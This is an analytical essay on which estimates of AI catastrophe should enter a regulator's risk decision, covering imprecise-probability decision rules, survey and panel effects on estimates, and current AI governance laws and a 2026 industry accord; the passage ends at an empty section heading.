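# Who decides which estimates of AI catastrophe count in a risk decision

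## What is an admissible range of risk estimates, and why does the verdict depend on it?

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and companies that build them, sometimes have to decide whether an activity such as releasing a new model carries an acceptable risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means very large-scale harm, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a loss of human control over AI systems. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency, so the decision rests on estimates. An estimate is a stated probability that a given AI catastrophe will happen within a given period, and it may come from a person, a group or a mathematical model.

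Competent people give different risk estimates, so whoever writes the decision rule must choose how to handle the disagreement. They can pool the estimates, which means combining them into one number by a formula such as an average, or keep them separate and test the activity against all of them. In the second case, the estimates that the rule must take into account, from the lowest to the highest, form the admissible range. The test also needs a tolerance limit, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the activity is still acceptable. An admitting body decides which estimates enter the range.

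### A panel of five

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new model. Five experts put the probability of a catastrophe within ten years at 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0008. The tolerance limit is 0.001, or one in a thousand. (These numbers are invented, and we will use them as an example throughout.) The regulator follows the worst-case rule, so she accepts the release only if the highest admitted estimate is at or below the limit. The highest is 0.0008, so she accepts it.

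Now a sixth expert joins with an estimate of 0.05, fifty times the limit. Under the same rule, the regulator must reject, even though the model and the first five estimates haven't changed. A pivotal estimate is one whose addition or removal changes the verdict. None of the original five estimates is pivotal on the original panel, since the regulator could drop any one of them and still accept.

Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on where the 0.05 came from. If the sixth expert has seen a danger that the other five missed, the rule has worked as intended. But she may be careless, or a competitor of the company may have found her and put her forward. The competitor would be an interested party, someone who gains from one verdict whatever the true risk is. The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, so any protection against careless or planted estimates has to come from how estimates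 are admitted.

### The range as a set of probabilities

The formal counterpart of the admissible range is a credal set, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term for a set of probability distributions that together represent a person's state of belief, with no weights among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as a "credal committee" in which each distribution represents one member's opinions. When the only two outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, an estimate p fixes a whole distribution (p for catastrophe, 1 − p for none), so the five experts supply five distributions.

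Two numbers mark the ends of the set. The lower probability of an event X is the smallest value that any distribution in the set P assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest:

lower P(X) = inf { p(X) : p in P }

upper P(X) = sup { p(X) : p in P }

For a finite list, inf and sup are the minimum and the maximum. For the panel in the worked example, the lower probability of catastrophe is 0.00001 and the upper probability is 0.0008. Adding the sixth expert raises the upper probability to 0.05 and leaves the lower one unchanged. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the original upper probability of 0.0008 for catastrophe is equivalent to a lower probability of 0.9992 for getting through the ten years without one.

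A credal set does not record how many experts gave each estimate. If forty experts gave 0.0002 instead of one, the set would be the same. Under pooling, the number of experts on each side usually matters. Levi gives a reason for leaving that information out, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. He argues that refusing to name a single probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence makes any such number arbitrary, rather than from confusion. Weights among experts are numbers too, and a regulator who cannot defend a single probability may find the weights no easier to defend.

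### Three decision rules and their direction

In symbols, with estimates p₁ to pₙ and tolerance limit t, the worst-case rule is: accept if and only if max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ t. It is a special case of what decision theorists call maxmin expected utility, which means rating each option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set and taking the option with the best rating. Suppose that release brings a benefit b if no catastrophe follows and a loss L if one does, and that refusal is worth zero either way. An expert with estimate p then gives release an expected utility of (1 − p)b − pL. This falls as p rises, so the highest estimate fixes the lowest utility, and release does at least as well as refusal exactly when

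max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ b / (b + L).

The right-hand side is the tolerance limit. Setting it at 0.001 means treating the catastrophe as 999 times as bad as the benefit is good. With b set to 1, the worst-case value of release is 0.2 on the original panel and −49 once the sixth expert joins. The derivation assumes that refusal is safe. If refusing one company only lets a more reckless one take its place, refusal also carries a risk of catastrophe, and the regulator needs admitted estimates of that risk too.

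Under the worst-case rule, adding an estimate can only push the verdict towards rejection, and removing one can only push it towards acceptance, because the verdict depends on the highest estimate in the range. Many additions don't change the verdict. An extra estimate of 0.0003 falls inside the range, and one of 0.0009 widens it without crossing the limit. But once the 0.05 is included, adding low estimates can't reverse the rejection, so the company has to get the 0.05 removed or the limit raised.

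A regulator could instead place the burden on those who want a restriction, using a lowest-estimate rule: restrict if and only if min(p₁, …, pₙ) > t. On the worked panel, the lowest estimate is 0.00001 with or without the sixth expert, so the company stays free to release. Adding estimates can lower the minimum but never raise it, which reverses the incentives. A company that wants to avoid restriction gains from admitting low estimates, while its opponents gain from excluding them.

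The economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which circulated from 1986, drops the usual assumption that a rational person can rank any two options. Instead, she considers a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. She leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. In Bewley's example, an investor would take up a new and hard-to-judge opportunity only if it had positive expected value under each of a large set of distributions. Applied to a panel, this is the unanimity rule, under which the panel acts only if all the estimates favour acting and otherwise keeps things as they are.

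The unanimity rule's implications for AI depend on what counts as the status quo. If the model is unreleased, the regulator permits release only when every estimate favours it. This is the worst-case rule, except that Bewley requires a strict improvement, so an estimate exactly at the limit would block release. If the model is already in use, she withdraws it only when every estimate lies above the limit, which is the lowest-estimate rule. With all six estimates admitted, an unreleased model stays unreleased and a released one stays on the market, although the experts disagree in the same way in both cases. Bewley acknowledges that the rule relies heavily on the assumption that people keep to the status quo, which he argues is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. He offers three accounts of what the status quo is. In one, it is the plan the person held before a new alternative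 appeared. A company with a planned launch date could try to use that account to claim that release was already the status quo.

| Rule | Five estimates | With 0.05 added | Additions can only favour | Exclusions can only favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Accept | Reject | Rejection | Acceptance |
| Lowest-estimate | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction | Restriction |
| Unanimity, model unreleased | Release | No release | No release | Release |
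| Unanimity, model in use | Stays in use | Stays in use | Staying in use | Withdrawal |

These directions do not depend on the panel's particular numbers. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) compare the unanimity and maxmin rules and restate a general result about closed and convex sets, which include their own boundary and every mixture of their members. (For the worked panel, this means including every value between 0.00001 and 0.0008, which moves neither end.) If one such set contains another, every ranking on which the larger set is unanimous also holds in the smaller one, and no option has a better worst-case value under the larger set. Conversely, if both conditions hold for all options, the first set contains the second.

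Unanimity often leaves a person without a ranking of her options, but she still has to choose. The same paper considers adding a principle it calls Caution, under which she takes an option whose value does not depend on the disputed probabilities unless she has a compelling reason to prefer an uncertain one. Together with a few standard conditions, Caution turns unanimity into maxmin, the worst-case rule. The lowest-estimate rule can be read as unanimity plus the opposite presumption, in favour of the uncertain option. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a demanding assumption and note a common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable.

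### Who fills the set?

All three rules take the set as their input, so one might expect the theory behind them to cover what belongs in it. The founding work on maxmin is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), published in a journal in 1989. It starts from a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether they are betting on red or black, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt the explanation that people know too little about the second urn to form one prior probability, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet at its minimum expected utility over the set.

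Read this way, the set sounds like a summary of what a person knows. The theorem itself runs in the other direction. In the published version, Gilboa and Schmeidler take as their primitive a preference relation, a record of which options someone prefers to which. They impose conditions on it. The person can compare any two options, and does so consistently. Blending each of two options with the same fixed prospect does not reverse her ranking of them (certainty-independence). When two options are equally good, a mixture of them is never worse than either (uncertainty aversion). Given these and two more technical conditions, they prove that a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probabilities exist such that she prefers f to g exactly when

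min over p in C of the expected utility of f ≥ min over p in C of the expected utility of g.

Provided that she is not indifferent between everything, C is unique. Her choices determine it.

The theorem is of little help to a body deciding which estimates to admit. An observer who had watched enough of a regulator's choices could use it to work out which set she had been acting on, but a regulator assembling a panel needs the set because she does not yet know what to choose. Gilboa, Schmeidler and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote to their 2010 paper, where they write that the 1989 set need not coincide with any probabilities the decision-maker receives from outside. Nehring (2016) goes further and argues, using the 1989 model as his case, that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour compactly but does not explain it. On that view, C does not contain the reasons why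 an estimate deserves a hearing.

Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a second interpretation, in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem and their axioms support the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. The problem then determines the set. For example, an urn with 100 balls, each red or black, has 101 possible mixes, so nobody needs to decide which ones to include, whereas a panel on AI catastrophe has no such list to draw on.

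Later theorists added the missing information to the model. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) let the decision-maker rank pairs (P, f), where f is an option and P is a set of probabilities that she has learned contains the true one. She selects a set φ(P) from P and applies maxmin to it. Under their axioms, φ(P) lies inside P, and a decision-maker who is more averse to imprecision selects a larger set. This separates what a person knows from how cautious she is, which the 1989 model cannot do. Giraud and Tallon, in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?*, argue that modelling the available information explicitly can also show whether a decision-maker's beliefs are wrong.

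In this example, the verdict depends entirely on P, and the regulator's attitude to imprecision makes no difference. In the most specific version of the model, a less cautious decision-maker uses a smaller set. She shrinks P towards a central point by a factor ε between 0 and 1, where 1 is full worst-case caution and 0 is none. For a range of probabilities of a single event, the central point is the midpoint. With the sixth expert on the panel, the range runs from 0.00001 to 0.05 and its midpoint is about 0.025, twenty-five times the tolerance limit, so even a regulator with ε = 0 would reject. With the original panel, even a regulator with ε = 1 would accept.

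Gajdos and colleagues take P as given. They state in a footnote that they provide no theory of how such information comes about, and that the decision-maker can choose between situations with more or less information but cannot modify the information itself. Those simplifications are reasonable for an urn, but in a public decision about AI, companies, critics and officials can all try to modify the information. No admitting body can guarantee the assumption that P contains the true probability, either. If the true risk in the worked panel is 0.05, a regulator who turns the sixth expert away also excludes the true probability from P.

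So neither the 1989 model nor the 2008 one specifies who should choose the set for a public decision. I suspect this is mostly because both concern a single decision-maker, for whom the credal committee is a metaphor and no one has to appoint its members. Work on several experts comes closer. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2009) models a decision-maker who draws on several sources, and separates her attitude to conflict among experts from her attitude to imprecision in each expert's report. But that theory covers only how to use the sources.

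In the survey *Learning from Experts*, Valsecchi (2018) found two approaches with very little contact between them. Bayesian decision theorists usually assume that experts report their probabilities honestly, and treat an expert as a mechanism that generates data. Game theorists treat the expert as a player with stakes in the outcome. Their standard result, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, is that an expert whose interests differ from the decision-maker's will not fully reveal what she knows. In that work, the expert manipulates the decision through what she says. But even if the sixth expert on the worked panel is sincere about her 0.05, an interested party could still determine the decision by getting her onto the panel or keeping her off it.

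## Where do estimates of AI catastrophe come from, and how does the choice of respondents move the range?

Published estimates of AI catastrophe come mainly from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, expert panels and risk models. Their organisers rarely had a particular release decision in mind, but a regulator assembling an admissible range today would have to start from their results. Her range would therefore depend on their choices about whom to ask, what to call a catastrophe and which figures to publish. Any one of those choices can determine whether the highest estimate is above or below her tolerance limit.

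### Whom the organisers invite

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of work by 169 forecasters. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, debated with others of their own type, and then debated in mixed groups before submitting forecasts again.

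AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the debates. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. A regulator who invited only superforecasters would therefore start from about an eighth of the AI experts' estimate.

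Later events do little to help her choose between the groups. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four AI benchmarks and competitions, the experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

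*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 22 people recruited because they disagreed about this risk. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median was 0.001 at the start, and the concerned group's was 0.25, or 250 times as high. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20.

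Suppose the regulator admits only the sceptics' median and keeps the limit of 0.001 from the worked panel, ignoring that the panel's estimates cover ten years. She accepts on the sceptics' opening figure, which is exactly at the limit, and rejects on their closing one. If she admits both groups, she rejects by a wide margin. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites the factor of 250 to illustrate how little agreement there is about AI risk. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the factor doesn't measure how widely experts in general differ.

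The effect of the choice of respondents is clearer when different populations answer nearly the same question. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question in the 2023 round, with a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band for an audience at Harvard, who answered an adapted version before the event began. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of free answers, and AI had progressed for two years between the surveys, but the organisers also point out that the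 audience was self-selected.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, asked the same question, gave estimates of about 10%. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly upwards. A body that accepted models as respondents could add hundreds of estimates in an afternoon, many of them from products of the companies under review.

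Other estimates come from public statements rather than surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated period, and OpenAI's Marcus Williams, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving gave his figure in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí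 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These people may know things that outsiders don't, but a range assembled from news reports includes only those who chose to speak, and their estimates cover different periods and conditions.

A body that decides whose estimates count could instead require respondents to be familiar with AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Someone who wants a high range can use this to argue that only people who know the safety literature are qualified, while someone who wants a low range can reply that people read that literature because they are already worried. The correlation is consistent with both arguments, so a familiarity requirement would probably raise the range without showing that the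 higher range was more accurate.

### Who answers

AI Impacts uses a fixed rule to choose which researchers to invite, which removes much of the organisers' discretion, but it can't control who replies. For its fourth survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

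Among everyone invited, the 51% could fall to about 4% if none of the people who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, or rise to about 96% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule out either.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it raises the estimates, because people who believe AI can transform the world are drawn to AI research and can easily imagine that change being for the worse. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew its list from. A fuller sample would give higher numbers if Hubinger and Irving are typical of their colleagues, but it might not if the people with the strongest views are the ones who speak to journalists.

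A study's respondents can also include its funder's staff. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panellists give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence data collection or analysis. Two of the bank's staff sat on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Two people can't move the average of a large panel far, but one person could change the result substantially if a regulator applied the worst-case rule to the individual answers.

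### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

The Delphi panel produced some of the highest short-term estimates. Its experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030 and divided the probability of each across five levels of severity. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching the most severe level if organisations carried on as usual. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the estimate was 21.5%, which fell to 12% with pragmatic countermeasures.

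The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. The financial threshold is fairly low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, so an expert who added up losses over five years could reach $100 billion with a 4% increase. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

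The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, shows the same effect within one panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The same experts gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant. They gave 5% assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans.

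| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None stated | 10% (median) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on the XPT | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% AI experts, 0.38% superforecasters (medians) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 20% concerned, 0.12% sceptics (closing medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% slow progress, 1% rapid (expert medians) |
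| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2% slow progress, 10% rapid (expert medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (expert median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

With a tolerance limit of 0.1%, the regulator's decision depends on which LEAP estimate for 2030 she uses. She accepts the risk at 0.08% and rejects it at 1%, although both estimates come from the same experts and concern the same event and deadline. She has to choose between the two assumptions about AI progress behind the estimates, or else count both estimates and reject the risk.

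The period an estimate covers can do the same. The XPT medians run from late 2022 to 2100, about 78 years. If the risk were the same in every decade, the superforecasters' 0.38% would come to about 0.05% per decade and the experts' 3% to about 0.4%, on opposite sides of the limit. But people disagree about how the risk is spread over time. The sceptics in the follow-up study spread theirs over the next thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated it before 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing and severity. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the full thousand years, including severe declines in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

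A regulator can't compare all these estimates with a single limit, because the limit b / (b + L) depends on L, the loss from the catastrophe in question. Suppose she chose 0.001 for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and she counts loss in proportion to deaths. For a catastrophe that kills one million, L is 800 times smaller and the limit rises to about 0.44, so the Delphi figure of 21.5% would pass. The real limit would be lower, since "more than a million" includes far worse events. Someone who wants a rejection can use the probability for the mild definition with the limit for the severe one, and few readers would notice.

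Smaller changes of wording also affect the estimates, but by a factor of two rather than 250. AI Impacts assigns each respondent at random to one of three versions of its question. One asks about future AI advances in general, another asks about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that every version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust.

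### Which figures the organisers report

The estimate also depends on how the organisers summarise the answers. The 1,321 researchers whose median was 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The median does not reflect how high those answers were. In a group of eleven, like each side of the follow-up study, the five highest forecasters could all raise their estimates to 100% without changing the median.

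Using percentiles to set a range excludes a fixed share of respondents in advance. The middle half of estimates from the XPT's AI experts ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The top of the range is therefore 12% if the regulator uses the quartiles and 3% if she uses only the median. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%. By definition, a quarter of each group gave estimates at or above its upper quartile.

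If she admits individual answers, the size of the panel matters. Because 51% of AI Impacts' respondents answered 10% or more, a random panel of five of them would include at least one such answer about 97% of the time (1 − 0.49⁵). A random panel of five superforecasters would include an answer of 0.38% or more equally often. Larger panels are almost certain to include a high estimate, so a worst-case rule applied to individual answers tends to reject everything when the panel is large enough.

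Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their estimate of 21.5%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's mean, not the range of expert opinion. As a panel grows, such an interval usually narrows, while the gap between the lowest and highest answers can only stay the same or widen. A regulator who used the interval as her admissible range would exclude many of the panellists without considering their reasons.

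### Estimates built from steps

Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps and ask about each one, instead of asking for the probability of catastrophe directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that a whole sequence of events succeeds, times the harm that follows. They first choose scenarios and estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much a model with given benchmark scores would change each factor. The experts give a most likely value and an interval. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws repeatedly from the resulting distributions to produce a distribution for the total risk.

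Splitting a catastrophe into steps gives experts narrower questions, some of which have data behind them, but it also multiplies their disagreements. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and the admitted estimates for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, run from 0.1 to 0.3, then the product runs from 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 to 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. A threefold disagreement at every step becomes a 243-fold disagreement about the result, nearly as large as the one between the sceptics and the concerned group.

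It also gives an interested party more ways to influence the result. With the limit at 0.001, the regulator rejects at the top of this range. If the admitting body turns away everyone who gave more than 0.1 for one particular step, the maximum falls to 0.3⁴ × 0.1 = 0.00081 and the regulator accepts, even though nobody has disputed an estimate of catastrophe. The choice of scenarios also lowers the total, because it leaves out harm from any scenario that nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't model every scenario and try to select representative ones.

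Some of the inputs are still weak. Murray and colleagues tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, and they explore using language models as estimators because few people know both AI and the relevant field. Anterola and colleagues, who apply the method to safety thresholds, describe their cyber parameters as illustrative. They decline to give a threshold for biological weapons because they consider the evidence insufficient.

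### Does any of these estimates deserve admission?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base public policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, they say, and a probability is only as credible as the method used to produce it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no class of similar past events. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress and its governance. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A good track record does not make these estimates reliable, because a forecaster could enormously overstate one-in-a-million risks with no visible effect on her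 score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and that governments should also ask which policies help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, which places the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

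Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters exaggerate has also become harder to defend as a general claim. The XPT participants underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, whom Narayanan and Kapoor would trust more if they had to choose, underestimated it by more. That doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because they make errors easier to detect. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers can see that it was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. Reviewers can readily check forecasts of annual cyber losses this way, but they can hardly check forecasts of extinction.

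An admitting body that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor could leave the range empty. The regulator would then allow every release under the worst-case rule, because no admitted estimate exceeds the limit, and restrict every release under the lowest-estimate rule, because no admitted estimate is at or below the limit. Each rule would do the opposite of what a cautious reading of it suggests, so an empty range is a poor way to express ignorance.

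The alternative is to admit every estimate from 0 to 1. Whatever the model can do, every release would then be rejected under the worst-case rule and none would be restricted under the lowest-estimate rule. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect accept this full range and apply the lowest-estimate rule. A critic who shares their doubts about the numbers but places the burden of proof on the company would reject every release.

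Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a way between these extremes. Experts would divide their confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The first number is the Belief in catastrophe, and one minus the second is its Plausibility. In his example, an estimate of 0.25 could come from an expert with no ignorance (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from one who knows almost nothing (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). In the second case, the Belief is 0.001 and the Plausibility is 0.997. Lohn warns that the two numbers don't always bound a probability once conflicting experts' judgments are combined.

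The same treatment matters more for low estimates. An expert who says 0.001 may have strong evidence against catastrophe, at (0.001, 0.999, 0), which gives a Plausibility of 0.001. Or she may have very little evidence of any kind, at (0.00001, 0.00999, 0.99), which gives 0.99. A regulator who compared Plausibility with her limit would allow release in the first case and refuse it in the second. Low estimates would then support release only if there was evidence that the catastrophe won't happen, and a company could not meet the test by finding more people who are unworried but have little evidence.

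Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much stronger for some events than for others. Nobody has data on extinction, but there are records of cyber losses, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones. An admitting body could therefore admit estimates only for events where the evidence meets some standard, but it would then need a separate rule for the rest. Otherwise the catastrophes people know least about would have no admitted estimates and would automatically pass under the worst-case rule.

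## Who has the authority to choose the estimates today?

In most decisions about releasing an advanced AI model, the company that built it chooses the estimates. Its staff assess the risk, and its executives decide whether the assessment is good enough. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have added duties to publish and ways to object, but have mostly left the first estimate and the first decision to the company. We can compare these arrangements by who produces the estimate, who may challenge it, who signs the decision, and whether there is a numerical limit or a rule on whose estimates count.

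### What the laws leave to the company

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, the company estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words, defines its own risk tiers, and goes ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. The company therefore supplies both the estimate and the limit, but it usually has to bring in independent evaluators and must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

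The Commission can challenge the result. It can demand documents, have experts of its choosing evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission selects the panel's members, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. This admission rule applies to the experts, not to their estimates. If the sixth expert from the panel in the worked example were a member, she could help to raise an alert over her estimate of 0.05, but the Commission could still do nothing.

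California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company chooses its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe them in the framework. Companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much third parties were involved. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework.

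According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds set how severe an event must be, but the definition gives regulators no limit on how probable it may be. For example, probability estimates of 0.00001 and 0.05 can both concern an event that kills 51 people.

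Two California bills from 2025 deal with the assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Such laws would give the state some control over who may act as an assessor, but they would not make assessors agree. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that assessors still find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. If two recognised assessors reached different estimates, someone would still have to choose between them.

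### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, adds reviewers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and the one-page text has no legal force.

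Each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

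Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended but does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A company could have a monitoring system that works exactly as designed and still face a 0.05 probability of catastrophe, because nobody designed the system to detect the failure that would cause it. A clean audit would therefore give a regulator no estimate to use in a worst-case rule.

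The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an audit firm complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells this kind of audit and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. But the gap she describes is still a serious problem for anyone relying on the accord, because two companies could both honour it with audits of very different quality.

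Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. According to Hindustan Times, he didn't name any members or explain how the committee would work. Such a committee could become an admitting body only if it had the power to decide which evidence a company must consider.

### What the companies have written for themselves

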